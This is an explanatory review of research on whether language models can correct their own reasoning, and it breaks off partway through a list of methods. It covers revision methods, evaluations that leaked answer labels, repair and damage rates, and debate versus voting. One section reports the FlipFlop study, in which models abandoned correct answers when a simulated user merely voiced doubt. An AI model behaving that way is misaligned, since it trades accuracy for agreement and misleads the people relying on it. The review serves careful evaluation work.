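# Testing whether language models correct themselves: fair comparisons between one-pass answers and repeated revision

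## What a claim of self-correction says, and what else could explain the gain

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It can answer a maths problem immediately or write out the intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and models generally solve multi-step problems better when they write one. A single pass is one chain of thought ending in one answer, with no separate review afterwards.

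In refinement, the model gets its own first draft back, writes a critique of it and then writes a new version, once or several times. If the model has no outside information about whether the draft was right, this is self-correction in the strict sense. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls it "intrinsic self-correction". Papers that claim self-correction typically report higher accuracy after revision than for the first draft on the same test questions, and attribute the gain to the model's review of its draft. That attribution can be wrong even when both accuracies are correct, because the revision step also adds computation, a second set of instructions and, in some studies, a hint about the correct answer.

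### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two procedures from 2023 became standard. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the simpler of the two, gives one model three prompts. The first asks for a draft. The second shows the model its draft and asks for specific, usable criticism. For a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model might point out the loop and propose the formula n(n+1)/2. The third asks for a new version that takes the feedback into account. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps, with earlier drafts and comments still in its prompt, until the feedback contains a stop signal or it has completed four rounds.

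The gains varied widely by task. With GPT-4, the score for dialogue responses, based on which of two responses a judge preferred, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the flat maths result to the critique, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source was available to identify wrong answers, the maths gain grew to more than 5 points.

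In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an "actor" attempts a task and an "evaluator" scores the attempt. After a failure, another model call writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the actor receives a memory of one to three such reflections for its next attempt. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts the result or the attempts run out.

Whether this counts as self-correction depends on what the evaluator bases its verdict on. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the answer label (the known correct answer), which a procedure under test must not see. On programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The self-written tests explain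 much of this contrast, because about 16% of the programs that passed them on MBPP were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests on 50 hard Rust problems. The full procedure solved 68%, a single attempt 60%, and reflection without tests 52%. Each gap is only four problems, so these figures are suggestive at best, but they are consistent with the maths result in Self-Refine.

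Test results, search engines, calculators and human reviewers all supply outside feedback, meaning information the model did not have when it wrote the draft. Revising with such feedback is a useful technique, but it differs from self-correction. Papers use the term differently, though. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-correction" for both, so readers have to check which one a given paper is about.

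Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency or majority voting, uses extra computation without any critique. The model answers the same question several times independently, and the most common answer becomes the final one. This helps when the right answers agree with one another and the wrong ones vary. One round of draft, critique and revision takes three model calls, so the natural comparison is with three independent samples. Calls differ in length, though, so counting tokens measures the computation better.

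### Repairs, damage and the net gain

Revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and it can do the reverse. The repair rate is the share of wrong first drafts that become right after revision. The damage rate is the share of right first drafts that become wrong. The net gain is accuracy after revision minus accuracy of the first draft, and the three quantities fit together exactly:

net gain = (1 − first-draft accuracy) × repair rate − first-draft accuracy × damage rate

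The first product is the fraction of all questions whose answers revision changed from wrong to right, and the second is the fraction it changed from right to wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this accounting holds for any set of questions graded by the same rule before and after revision, and is not a theory about models.

Take an invented test of 100 questions. The first draft is right on 60. Revision repairs 8 of the 40 wrong answers, a repair rate of 20%, and breaks 5 of the 60 right ones, a damage rate of 8.3%. The net gain is 0.40 × 20% − 0.60 × 8.3%, or 3 points, and accuracy rises from 60% to 63%. Now hold both rates fixed and change only the starting accuracy:

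| First-draft accuracy | Repaired per 100 | Broken per 100 | Net gain (points) | Damage rate at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 4.2 | +5.8 | 20.0% |
| 60% | 8.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 7.5 | −5.5 | 2.2% |

A model that starts at 50% accuracy stays there if it breaks right answers at the same rate as it fixes wrong ones. A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so revision improves its accuracy only if the rate at which it breaks right answers is less than one ninth of the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. At 95%, the limit is one nineteenth.

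Whether revision raises accuracy depends partly on how many answers were right to begin with. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked individual answers through revision in 29 models whose weights are public. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share and spoiled only 5.4%. Yet the small model gained 25.5 points and the large one lost 1.1, because the small model started at 17.4% accuracy and the large one at about 89%. Revision also did more harm on easier questions in the materials-science test *MatSciBench* (2025), where it lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones.

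Prompts that raise the repair rate tend to raise the damage rate too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, compared two ways of asking Llama3-8B to reconsider its answers on three benchmarks. Repeating the question gave an average repair rate of 29.3% and a damage rate of 9.1%. A prompt that urged the model to look for errors raised these to 48.7% and 32.2%. Some researchers therefore try to use neutral wording. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific one.

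Anyone deploying a revision procedure would want to know how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, but the accuracies before and after revision don't show either rate. A rise from 60 to 63 right answers out of 100 could come from 3 corrections and no spoiled answers, or from 40 corrections and 37 spoiled answers.

### Three questions behind one accuracy table

A table with a "before" column and an "after" column invites a reader to settle three separate questions at once.

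The net gain shows whether the revised answers are better than the drafts, but only for the drafts that the researchers happened to elicit. In Zhang's run, Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% on GSM8K before revision and 43.0% after. The starting score is strangely low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for the model's predecessor, Llama3-8B. A better first prompt would probably have raised the score more than the revision did.

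Testing whether refinement is the best use of a given amount of computation requires comparing it with another procedure that uses the same measured amount per question. The obvious alternative is repeated sampling. Comparing refinement with its own draft doesn't answer this question, because refinement can improve on the draft and still do worse than repeated sampling.

A model can fix many of its wrong answers without finding any errors in them. Suppose it has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly, and when asked to revise, it ignores its draft and answers afresh. It will fix 60% of its wrong answers and break 40% of its right ones, for a net gain of zero. To test whether a critique causes an improvement, a study therefore has to compare revision after a critique with a second attempt made without one.

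The evidence on this last question is mixed. Madaan and colleagues ran such a test by having ChatGPT speed up computer programs. The model optimised 23.9% of programs in one pass, 24.8% when it revised with no feedback, and 27.5% with specific feedback, so most of the small gain depended on the feedback. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, by contrast, tested five models on 709 multiple-choice maths questions. Over ten repeated runs, four models did no better when they reconsidered an answer than when they generated a new one, and the fifth did slightly worse. Human annotators under the same conditions improved from 83% to 88%. However, the models reconsidered their answers in a single second pass, so the result applies less directly to procedures with a separate critique step.

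### The rival explanations

Six other things can produce a gain that looks like self-correction:

- The procedure may have access to answer labels, for example to stop revising as soon as an answer is right, which makes damage impossible.
- The revision prompt may contain requirements or examples that the first prompt lacked, so that the model is following fuller instructions and not catching errors.
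- Revision uses extra computation, which might have bought as much accuracy in some other form.
- Answer extraction, the program step that reads the final answer out of the model's text before grading, may fail on the draft and succeed on the revision.
- A human or automatic scorer may reward longer or more polished wording when the substance has not improved.
- Researchers may have selected tasks on which revision happens to help.

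Because the grader has to extract an answer from each draft, content changes should be distinguished from format changes. In a content change, the grader could read the answer in both drafts, and the answer itself changed. A format change affects only whether the grader could read the answer. In *MatSciBench*, extraction errors accounted for only 3.5% of successful revisions, but the share may be larger elsewhere.

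The choice of benchmark alone can determine whether self-correction appears to help. In Zhang's data, always accepting the revision reduced accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K. As a safeguard, researchers can also hold out some questions, meaning they leave them unused while choosing their prompts, thresholds and methods.

### How a 2024 survey judged the early studies

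Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024. They held that a study of whether a model can improve its own answers should start from the best first drafts the model can produce with the information available to the revision step. They called a design unfair if it started from weaker drafts, and unrealistic if it relied on information no real user would have, such as answer labels.

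Several well-known experiments did not test self-correction fairly. Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment used the correct labels as feedback. So did RCI, a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues, which stopped revising an answer once it matched the label and so could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In work on removing harmful content, researchers often compared the revision with a first draft whose prompt had not asked for harmless text. Self-Refine used weak or wrong instructions for some first drafts, including examples with incorrect target labels, but proper instructions for the revisions.

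They concluded that no major study had shown successful self-correction from prompting alone, under fair conditions, on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. They also found that revision works with reliable outside feedback, and that models can learn it by training on large sets of corrections. They thought the main weakness was in the critique, because models could usually act on good feedback but struggled to produce it.

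This verdict is about the quality of the evidence, and fair evidence could still turn up. It also concerns models that are now more than two years old. The survey's checklist is less dated. For a claim that revision improves on the draft, it requires strong first prompts and no answer labels. For a claim that refinement beats other methods, it requires a comparison with methods that use a similar amount of compute. It also requires studies that report failure to have given the revision step a strong prompt.

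### Telling a gain from luck

Even a fair design can show a gain by chance. In a paired comparison, researchers grade both procedures on the same questions and set aside those that both get right or both get wrong. This removes much of the noise from differences in question difficulty. In the invented example, 13 questions remain, of which revision repaired 8 and broke 5. McNemar's test gives the probability that 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. Here it is 58%, so the 3-point gain is not good evidence that revision helps.

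A 95% interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range, using a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, the measured difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and recommends computing the standard error from the paired differences. For the 3-point gain, the paired interval runs from about −4 to +10 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from unrelated sets of questions would widen it to between −10 and +17. With 1,000 questions and the same rates, the paired interval narrows to between 0.8 and 5.2 points and no longer includes zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one, based on 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard.

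Testing many methods also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Someone who tries 20 useless revision prompts, each in an independent test, then has a 64% chance of at least one false success. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 prompts. Holm's version applies that threshold only to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the rest. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice testing, counts the questions each method fixed and broke, applies McNemar's test, and corrects for 36 comparisons per benchmark. The same approach would suit revision experiments well. The number of comparisons has to include the prompts that researchers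 tried and dropped, which readers of a finished paper usually cannot see.

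## Answer labels and unequal instructions: the 2023 re-test of published gains

Some of the largest gains reported from revision in 2023 were on reasoning benchmarks. Kim and colleagues reported improvements with their RCI method of about 7% on GSM8K and about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Shinn and colleagues reported a significant gain on HotpotQA. Both groups let the procedure consult the answer labels. Later that year, Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment with and without the labels.

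The researchers mostly kept the published prompts and allowed at most two rounds of review and revision. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets, with 1,221 questions for CommonSenseQA and 100 for HotpotQA. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on only 200 random questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. They used the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5 because an earlier one almost always judged its first answer to be correct.

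### Stopping at the right answer

If labels are available, revision stops as soon as an answer matches the key; otherwise, the model reviews every answer, including the right ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | First draft | Up to two rounds, with labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
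| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Scores rose in every test that used answer labels and in none that didn't. The gains with labels were almost inevitable, because revision stopped once the answer was correct and so could fix wrong answers without spoiling right ones. Under that rule, even random guesses will look useful, as will any other source of new answers.

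Huang and colleagues calculated how much random guessing would improve GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA. The model got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, and each of those questions had four options left. Picking two different options at random would find the right answer half the time, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Two rounds of review and revision raised it to 89.7%, so chance alone would have supplied 12.1 of the 13.9 points gained. Trying all four remaining options would have brought the score to 100%.

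The comparison is worse for GPT-4. Random guessing would have raised its score from 82.0% to 91.0%, while its own revisions raised it only to 85.5%. GPT-4 corrected 7 of its 36 wrong answers, most likely because it usually kept the answer it had, so the result doesn't show that it reasons worse than chance. A score obtained with labels therefore depends heavily on how readily a model changes its answer, whether or not it has a good reason to.

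GPT-3.5's 8.4-point gain on GSM8K required some arithmetic, since the problems have no short list of options to guess from. But the gain doesn't show that the model found its own errors, because it had up to three attempts at each problem and the successful one was identified using the answer key.

Such an experiment can legitimately be used to estimate what a model could do with a perfect checker, and in programming a good set of tests can come close to one. But someone who already has the answer to a maths problem has little need for the model. Huang and colleagues also complained that some papers mentioned their use of labels only in less prominent sections, which helps explain why readers mistook the gains for self-correction.

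### What happened to the answers without labels

After two rounds without labels, GPT-3.5 had kept its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. Among the rest, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, which lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points.

On CommonSenseQA, accuracy fell much further, by 37.7 points in a single round. The model must therefore have changed nearly half of its right answers to wrong ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong answers. Huang and colleagues put this down to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question. One question was what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound", but on review it switched to "competition" on the grounds that fencers use blunted swords in regulated matches.

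Some of these losses are small. GPT-4's fall on CommonSenseQA, from 82.0% to 79.5%, is a difference of five questions. GPT-3.5's first-round loss on GSM8K is about 11 questions out of 1,319, or 0.8 points. When the researchers repeated single-pass answering nine times with a slightly older release, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.91 points, so a loss of that size could easily be noise. For most of the table, it is safe to conclude that the gain disappeared, but the evidence that revision did harm is weaker. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA is too large to be noise, but it comes from one model with one review prompt.

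Huang and colleagues offered an informal explanation. If a model is well trained and the first prompt is good, the first answer should already be about the best it can give under that prompt. A request for review adds no information about the problem, but it does add text that the new answer has to fit along with the question. They contrasted this with cases where the later prompt contains something useful that the earlier one lacked.

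### A requirement that only the reviewer received

Self-Refine's constrained-writing task gave the model different instructions for the first draft and the feedback. The model received 20 to 30 words, had to write coherent text using them, and was scored on the percentage that appeared. Madaan and colleagues' first prompt showed ten examples of word lists with matching sentences, followed by the new list, but didn't include an instruction to use every word. The feedback prompt asked which words were missing from the draft.

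In the original study, this procedure raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues reran it with GPT-3.5, coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1%. One of their sample outputs was a single sentence that used 16 of the 30 words. They then wrote a new first prompt, without any tuning, that told the model to write a paragraph including all the words. One call with that prompt reached 81.8% coverage, compared with 61.1% after seven calls with refinement. When they applied Self-Refine's revision procedure to these better drafts, coverage fell to 75.1%.

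Besides adding the missing instruction, the new prompt asked for a paragraph, whereas the old examples had shown single sentences. Thirty unrelated words fit into a paragraph much more easily, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the words "include all". The change may also help to explain the fall to 75.1%, since the feedback prompt referred to a sentence and the model may have cut the text down. The experiment does show that describing the task properly at the start could produce most of the gain from refinement.

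This task should also have favoured revision. Kamoi and colleagues point out that checking whether given words appear in a text is easy, and they expect self-correction to work well on such tasks. A model that reliably noticed missing words could have improved even the drafts that scored 81.8%.

From this case, Huang and colleagues concluded that researchers should put equal effort into the prompts for the first draft and the revision. If the revision prompt contains a requirement, a worked example or a format instruction, the first prompt should contain it too, as long as it could have been written before anyone saw the draft. Tuning should also be equal, because a team that tries ten wordings of the review prompt and only one of the first prompt gives revision an advantage, even if both prompts contain the same requirements.

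The rule leaves some room for revision. Huang and colleagues accepted that revision can help change the style of a response or make it safer. It may be hard to specify in advance everything a safe answer should avoid, so a detailed check of the actual text can find problems that a general instruction would miss. They saw no comparable advantage in telling a model to look for unspecified problems in a maths solution.

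### Review prompts that presuppose an error

Most of these experiments used the instruction "find problems with your answer". This presupposes that there are problems, so a model trained to follow instructions will tend to report some.

In one GSM8K problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts cost $5 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that 30 days would cost $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it correctly calculated that a pack of four lasts two days and so costs $2.50 a day, but then multiplied this daily cost by 15, the number of packs, and got $37.50. The same instruction also led GPT-3.5 to fix a wrong answer to a problem about party bags. It had subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18, and on review it corrected the mistake and answered $24.

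Huang and colleagues tested whether gentler wording would help GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where its first drafts scored 75.9%. After two rounds with the original instruction, it scored 74.7%. It scored 75.4% when asked to determine whether the answer was correct and to look for problems only if it was wrong, and 74.4% when asked to verify the answer and explain. All three scores were below that of the first drafts and within a point of one another.

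Wording mattered much more in later work on another model, Llama3-8B. Yang and colleagues tried repeating the question, urging the model to look for errors, and stressing confidence in the answer. The last prompt had an average damage rate of only 3.8%, but its repair rate was also low, at 14.6%. Applying the rates they measured on each benchmark to the model's starting accuracy gives the following scores after revision, in percent (MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects).

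| Benchmark | First draft | Question repeated | Confidence prompt | Error-seeking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 | 78.1 | 75.9 | 69.1 |
| MMLU | 62.2 | 64.0 | 62.3 | 57.8 |
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 64.8 | 63.2 | 57.5 |

Using this model, one team could have reported that self-correction works and another that it fails, only because their second prompts differed by a sentence or two. Yang and colleagues suggested that such differences might explain part of the disagreement in the literature. The best results in the table came from the prompt that didn't request a review. Asking again gives the model a second attempt with its first answer in view, so a gain from asking again is weak evidence that the model can find errors.

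In a separate study, *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond when a user doubts their answers. Their FlipFlop experiment used 67,640 short conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks. In each one, the model answered a question, and a simulated user challenged the answer whether it was right or wrong. The model could then confirm its answer or switch. On average, models switched 46% of the time and lost 17 points of accuracy.

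The size of the loss depended on the challenge:

| Challenge | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0% | −17.9 |
| The user reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | −22.9 |

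Adding "I don't think so" to "Are you sure?" nearly tripled the loss in accuracy. The four extra words imply that the answer is wrong, but the simulated user said them after right and wrong answers alike, so they gave no information about which answers were correct. Laban and colleagues interpreted the results as sycophancy, the tendency of models to adopt a user's apparent view even when doing so makes their answers less accurate. The experiment is therefore only partly comparable to self-correction, where no user has expressed a view. The plain "Are you sure?" is the closest match to a review prompt, and it still lowered accuracy by 8 points.

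All ten models were still more likely to change an answer when it was wrong, so their decisions were not random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but about 88% of its initial answers were right. Per 100 questions, it therefore changed roughly nine right answers and between three and four wrong ones. Its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every wrong answer it changed, and the measured drop was 6.4 points.

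### The confidence reply: "If-or-Else"

If leading prompts cause the damage, a better prompt might prevent it. In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a review prompt, "If-or-Else", which told the model to keep its answer if it was very confident and otherwise to update it. If the answer changed, they used a further prompt to point out that the model had given two answers and to ask for the best one.

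They tested this on four models and five text benchmarks, including GSM8K and HotpotQA. The average scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | First draft | "Find problems" prompt | If-or-Else | If-or-Else with final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-Medium | 74.8 | 57.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

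The full procedure beat the first draft on every benchmark for every model, with average gains ranging from 0.5 to 3.4 points. It beat the "find problems" prompt by much more, especially with Mistral-Medium, but most of that margin was due to the other prompt's poor results.

With the November release of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the "find problems" prompt changed 6.9% of all answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right. The If-or-Else prompt changed 2.7% from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The new wording turned a loss in accuracy into a small gain because the model spoiled less than half as many right answers, even though it also fixed slightly fewer wrong ones.

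Li and colleagues argued that this works because models can judge their own confidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same 100 GSM8K questions ten times and divided the questions by how consistent the answers were. On the 87 consistent questions, the "find problems" prompt lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 77.4%. On the other 13, it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 39.2%. This fits their explanation, but 13 questions are very few, and the same pattern would be expected if confidence played no part in the revision. When most first answers are wrong, even indiscriminate changes can help, because most of the answers they change were already wrong.

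Small prompt changes on GSM8K were a better test of the wording. When Li and colleagues added the instruction to find problems to their own prompt, accuracy with the June release fell from 77.1% to 75.9%, compared with 74.9% for the first draft. That supports the view that such phrases cause unwarranted doubt. But adding "please" raised accuracy from 77.1% to 77.9%. This 0.8-point gain is as large as the whole gain from the basic If-or-Else prompt with the November release (80.1% to 80.9%), so it's hard to be sure that confidence explains the result.

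The If-or-Else prompt also told the model to put its final answer between pairs of hash signs, which matters in a later replication on answer format.

### The neutral reply: balanced wording and no randomness

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) answered Huang and colleagues more directly. They kept the prompt for the first draft but changed the temperature and the wording of the review.

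Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Huang and colleagues had used a setting of 1, under which the model samples tokens in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. At zero, it should in principle always pick the most likely token, although the output of OpenAI's models still varied somewhat. If a model assigns 70% probability to the verdict that its draft is right, it will give the opposite verdict in 30% of runs at temperature 1, about 16% at 0.5, and none at zero. Liu and colleagues argued that these chance reversals replace correct answers with wrong ones.

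Their measurements on CommonSenseQA partly agreed with this. GPT-3.5 revised less well as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 hardly changed. They attributed the difference to the order in which the models wrote their verdict and reasoning. GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict first and then justify it, so one unlucky token could decide the verdict. GPT-4 reasoned first, so the text it had already written largely determined its verdict.

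To test the effect of wording, they compared three sets of review prompts, all at zero temperature. The first, from Huang and colleagues, told the model to find problems. The second asked it to check whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided the words "correct" and "incorrect", instead asking whether the response gave "the most appropriate answer" and then telling the model to answer the original question. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks, in percent.

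| Model | First draft | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 73.50 | 75.93 |
| GPT-4 | 89.09 | 80.52 | 86.66 | 89.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 55.75 | 56.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 71.78 | 74.76 |

With the randomness removed, the "find problems" prompts still lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points for three of the models. Wording made a larger difference than randomness. Even the prompt wording that sounds balanced to a human reader lowered accuracy for those three models.

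The neutral prompts raised the average score for all four models. Liu and colleagues reported these gains as statistically significant, but they are small, and uneven for GPT-3.5. Its score rose by one question out of 1,221 on CommonSenseQA (from 75.92% to 76.00%) and by four out of 1,319 on GSM8K. Much of the rest of its gain came from 100 HotpotQA questions, where its score rose from 31% to 47%. Without those questions, its average gain would drop from 1.1 points to about 0.6.

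The HotpotQA score is suspicious in any case. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the supporting text for 100 HotpotQA questions, and the two GPT-3.5 releases they tested scored 51% and 61% on their first drafts. Liu and colleagues' release scored lower than both even after revision, so something was probably wrong with its drafts. The problem may have been the first prompt or a grader that rejected correct answers because they were worded unexpectedly.

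Their tests of the Qwen 2.5 models show a similar oddity. On GSM8K, the model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 74.5% on its first draft, while the one with only 3 billion scored 85.2%. A larger model from the same family shouldn't score so much lower on grade-school arithmetic. Neutral revision raised the larger model's score to 88.6%, an apparent gain of 14 points, but the "find problems" prompts also raised it to 86.2%. The most likely explanation is a poor first draft, since even prompts known to cause damage brought a gain of nearly 12 points.

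Liu and colleagues also addressed Huang and colleagues' question of why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer the first time. They replied that models sometimes answer wrongly even though they have the relevant knowledge. If these slips are random and the model is otherwise better than chance, they will lower its score below its true ability. This is a reasonable explanation of why there might be errors to correct, but only measurements can show whether a review removes more slips than it introduces.

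### Equal effort applied to the replies

Huang and colleagues had anticipated such replies. They thought it entirely plausible that someone would find a review prompt that helped on a particular benchmark, but argued that searching for one draws on feedback from people or from training examples, so the resulting gain would not count as intrinsic self-correction.

Taken strictly, this objection would make their claim very hard to refute, because critics could dismiss any successful prompt as the product of a search. The wording of a neutral prompt contains no information about whether a given answer is right. If a researcher writes the prompt once and reuses it on new questions, the model is still revising without outside help. It is fairer to test whether the wording works on held-out questions and whether the same effort would have improved the first prompt just as much.

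Both replies are incomplete by the second test. Liu and colleagues compared three sets of review prompts, all with the same first prompt. Li and colleagues tried several phrasings of their review prompt on GSM8K, but varied the first prompt only by including or omitting an instruction to reason step by step. That change alone raised the score by 1.5 points, from 73.4% to 74.9%, which is more than the average gain from neutral revision for any of the four models in Liu and colleagues' main comparison.

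One of Liu and colleagues' smaller experiments comes close to the missing comparison. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered without a chain of thought. Revision that put the reasoning before the verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score as a single pass with a chain of thought. Applying the same kind of revision to the chain-of-thought answers raised accuracy to 76.49%, a gain of seven questions out of 1,221.

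## Equal token cost: refinement against repeated sampling

Revising an answer takes more computation than writing a first draft. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls. The same number of calls could instead produce seven independent answers, with a vote to choose among them. Researchers have compared these two uses of computation since 2023, at first by counting answers and later by counting tokens.

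### Debate and voting

Huang and colleagues made an early comparison using multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. They copied the 2023 method of Du and colleagues, who had used three copies and compared the result with a vote among three independent answers. But three copies that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce nine answers. Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and also allowed repeated sampling up to nine answers. A single answer scored 76.7%.

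| Answers per question | Debate | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored over 6 points higher than a single answer, but less than one point higher than a vote among three answers. When debate and repeated sampling each used nine answers, debate scored 5.2 points lower, a difference of about 69 questions. The second round of debate did not raise its score, while three more independent samples raised the score of repeated sampling by 2.9 points. Comparing the methods by number of answers also favors debate, because it leaves out the tokens each copy uses to read the others' solutions.

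Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. They had five copies of a model answer each question, then either took a vote immediately or let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds first. With Qwen2.5-7B, the immediate vote averaged 76.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best of nine debate variants and 72.1% for a single copy. With Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

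Qwen scored lower with debate than with voting only because of one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and that debate variant 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.3 points without the arithmetic test. Debate therefore added little or nothing to voting, but there is less evidence that it generally did harm.

Choi and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation, which models each copy's beliefs as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, and whenever it reads another copy's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. If all the copies start with the same beliefs, the expected share of balls for the right answer stays the same from round to round (the share is a martingale). A particular debate may move towards or away from the right answer,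 but on average the individual copies get no more accurate, so any improvement has to come from the vote.

The theorem assumes that the copies count one another's answers without weighing the arguments. That assumption would fail if a copy could recognise a better argument. But in the experiments, the individual copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts.

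### Seven strategies under one cap

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared seven strategies, including repeated sampling, debate, Reflexion and prompts that ask for a plan first. They capped each at 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question and used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Repeated sampling usually performed best. The exception was HotpotQA, where it only matched debate and Reflexion and did worse than voting among answers written with a plan-first prompt.

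Wang and colleagues used six copies of the model for debate, so the first six calls were identical to repeated sampling. From the seventh call, the copies could see earlier answers, and accuracy rose more slowly than with fresh samples. The answers also became less varied with each round, which weakens the final vote because it can't correct a mistake that has spread to most of the copies.

Tree of Thoughts is a self-assessment strategy that did outperform repeated sampling in one test. The model proposes partial solutions, evaluates them and drops the unpromising ones. The researchers tested it on the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. With GPT-4, it won by a wide margin even after they accounted for its token use, and it did much worse when they replaced the evaluations with random choices. With GPT-3.5, repeated sampling was better. The game resembles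 the tasks that Kamoi and colleagues exempted from their negative conclusion, since checking a proposed solution takes only simple arithmetic.

Wang and colleagues published no confidence intervals or significance tests. With 100 questions per benchmark, many of the differences they found could be noise.

### How 16 samples give a whole cost curve

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with a more careful design. The study used three small models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It covered seven methods, none of which had access to the answer labels:

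- **Single greedy pass:** one chain of thought at temperature zero.
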